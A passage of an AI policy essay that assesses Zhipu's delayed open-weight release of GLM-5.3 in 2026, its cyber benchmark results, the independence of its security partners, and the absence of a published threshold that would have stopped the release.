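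A stronger candidate is Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. It also published the model's scores on two tests of cyber ability, CyberGym and ExploitBench. This was an improvement, since Zhipu had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5 and reported no safety results for GLM-5.2. However, it is unclear how independent the partners were.

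The delay fits both the Seoul promise of external red-teaming and the December promise on open releases. But nothing links Zhipu's decision to either text, and other motives are plausible. CAISI's report had drawn attention to the cyber abilities of Zhipu's models, and open models with such abilities were already controversial. The delay may also have helped Zhipu's paid service, since nobody could download the model for two weeks.

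The precautions were also temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them and doesn't forbid harmful uses. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning about open models with advanced cyber skills. The risk he described is real, although OpenAI competes with Zhipu and profits from keeping its best models closed.

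A published framework would have made the delay much more informative. Zhipu could have specified in advance which ExploitBench score would stop a release, and outsiders could have compared the result with that limit. Outsiders now know how well GLM-5.3 did on the tests, but not what score would have led Zhipu to keep the weights private.
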